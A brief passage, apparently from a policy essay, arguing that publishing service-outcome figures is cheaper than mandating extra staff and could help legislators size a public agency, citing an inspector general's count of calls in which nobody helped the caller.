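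Publishing the figures would cost less than hiring extra staff and would leave companies free to use whatever mix of people and software solves the most problems. It would put less pressure on a public agency than on a company, because claimants can't go elsewhere. Legislators could still use the figures to decide how many employees the agency needs, as they could use the inspector general's count of calls in which nobody helped the caller.
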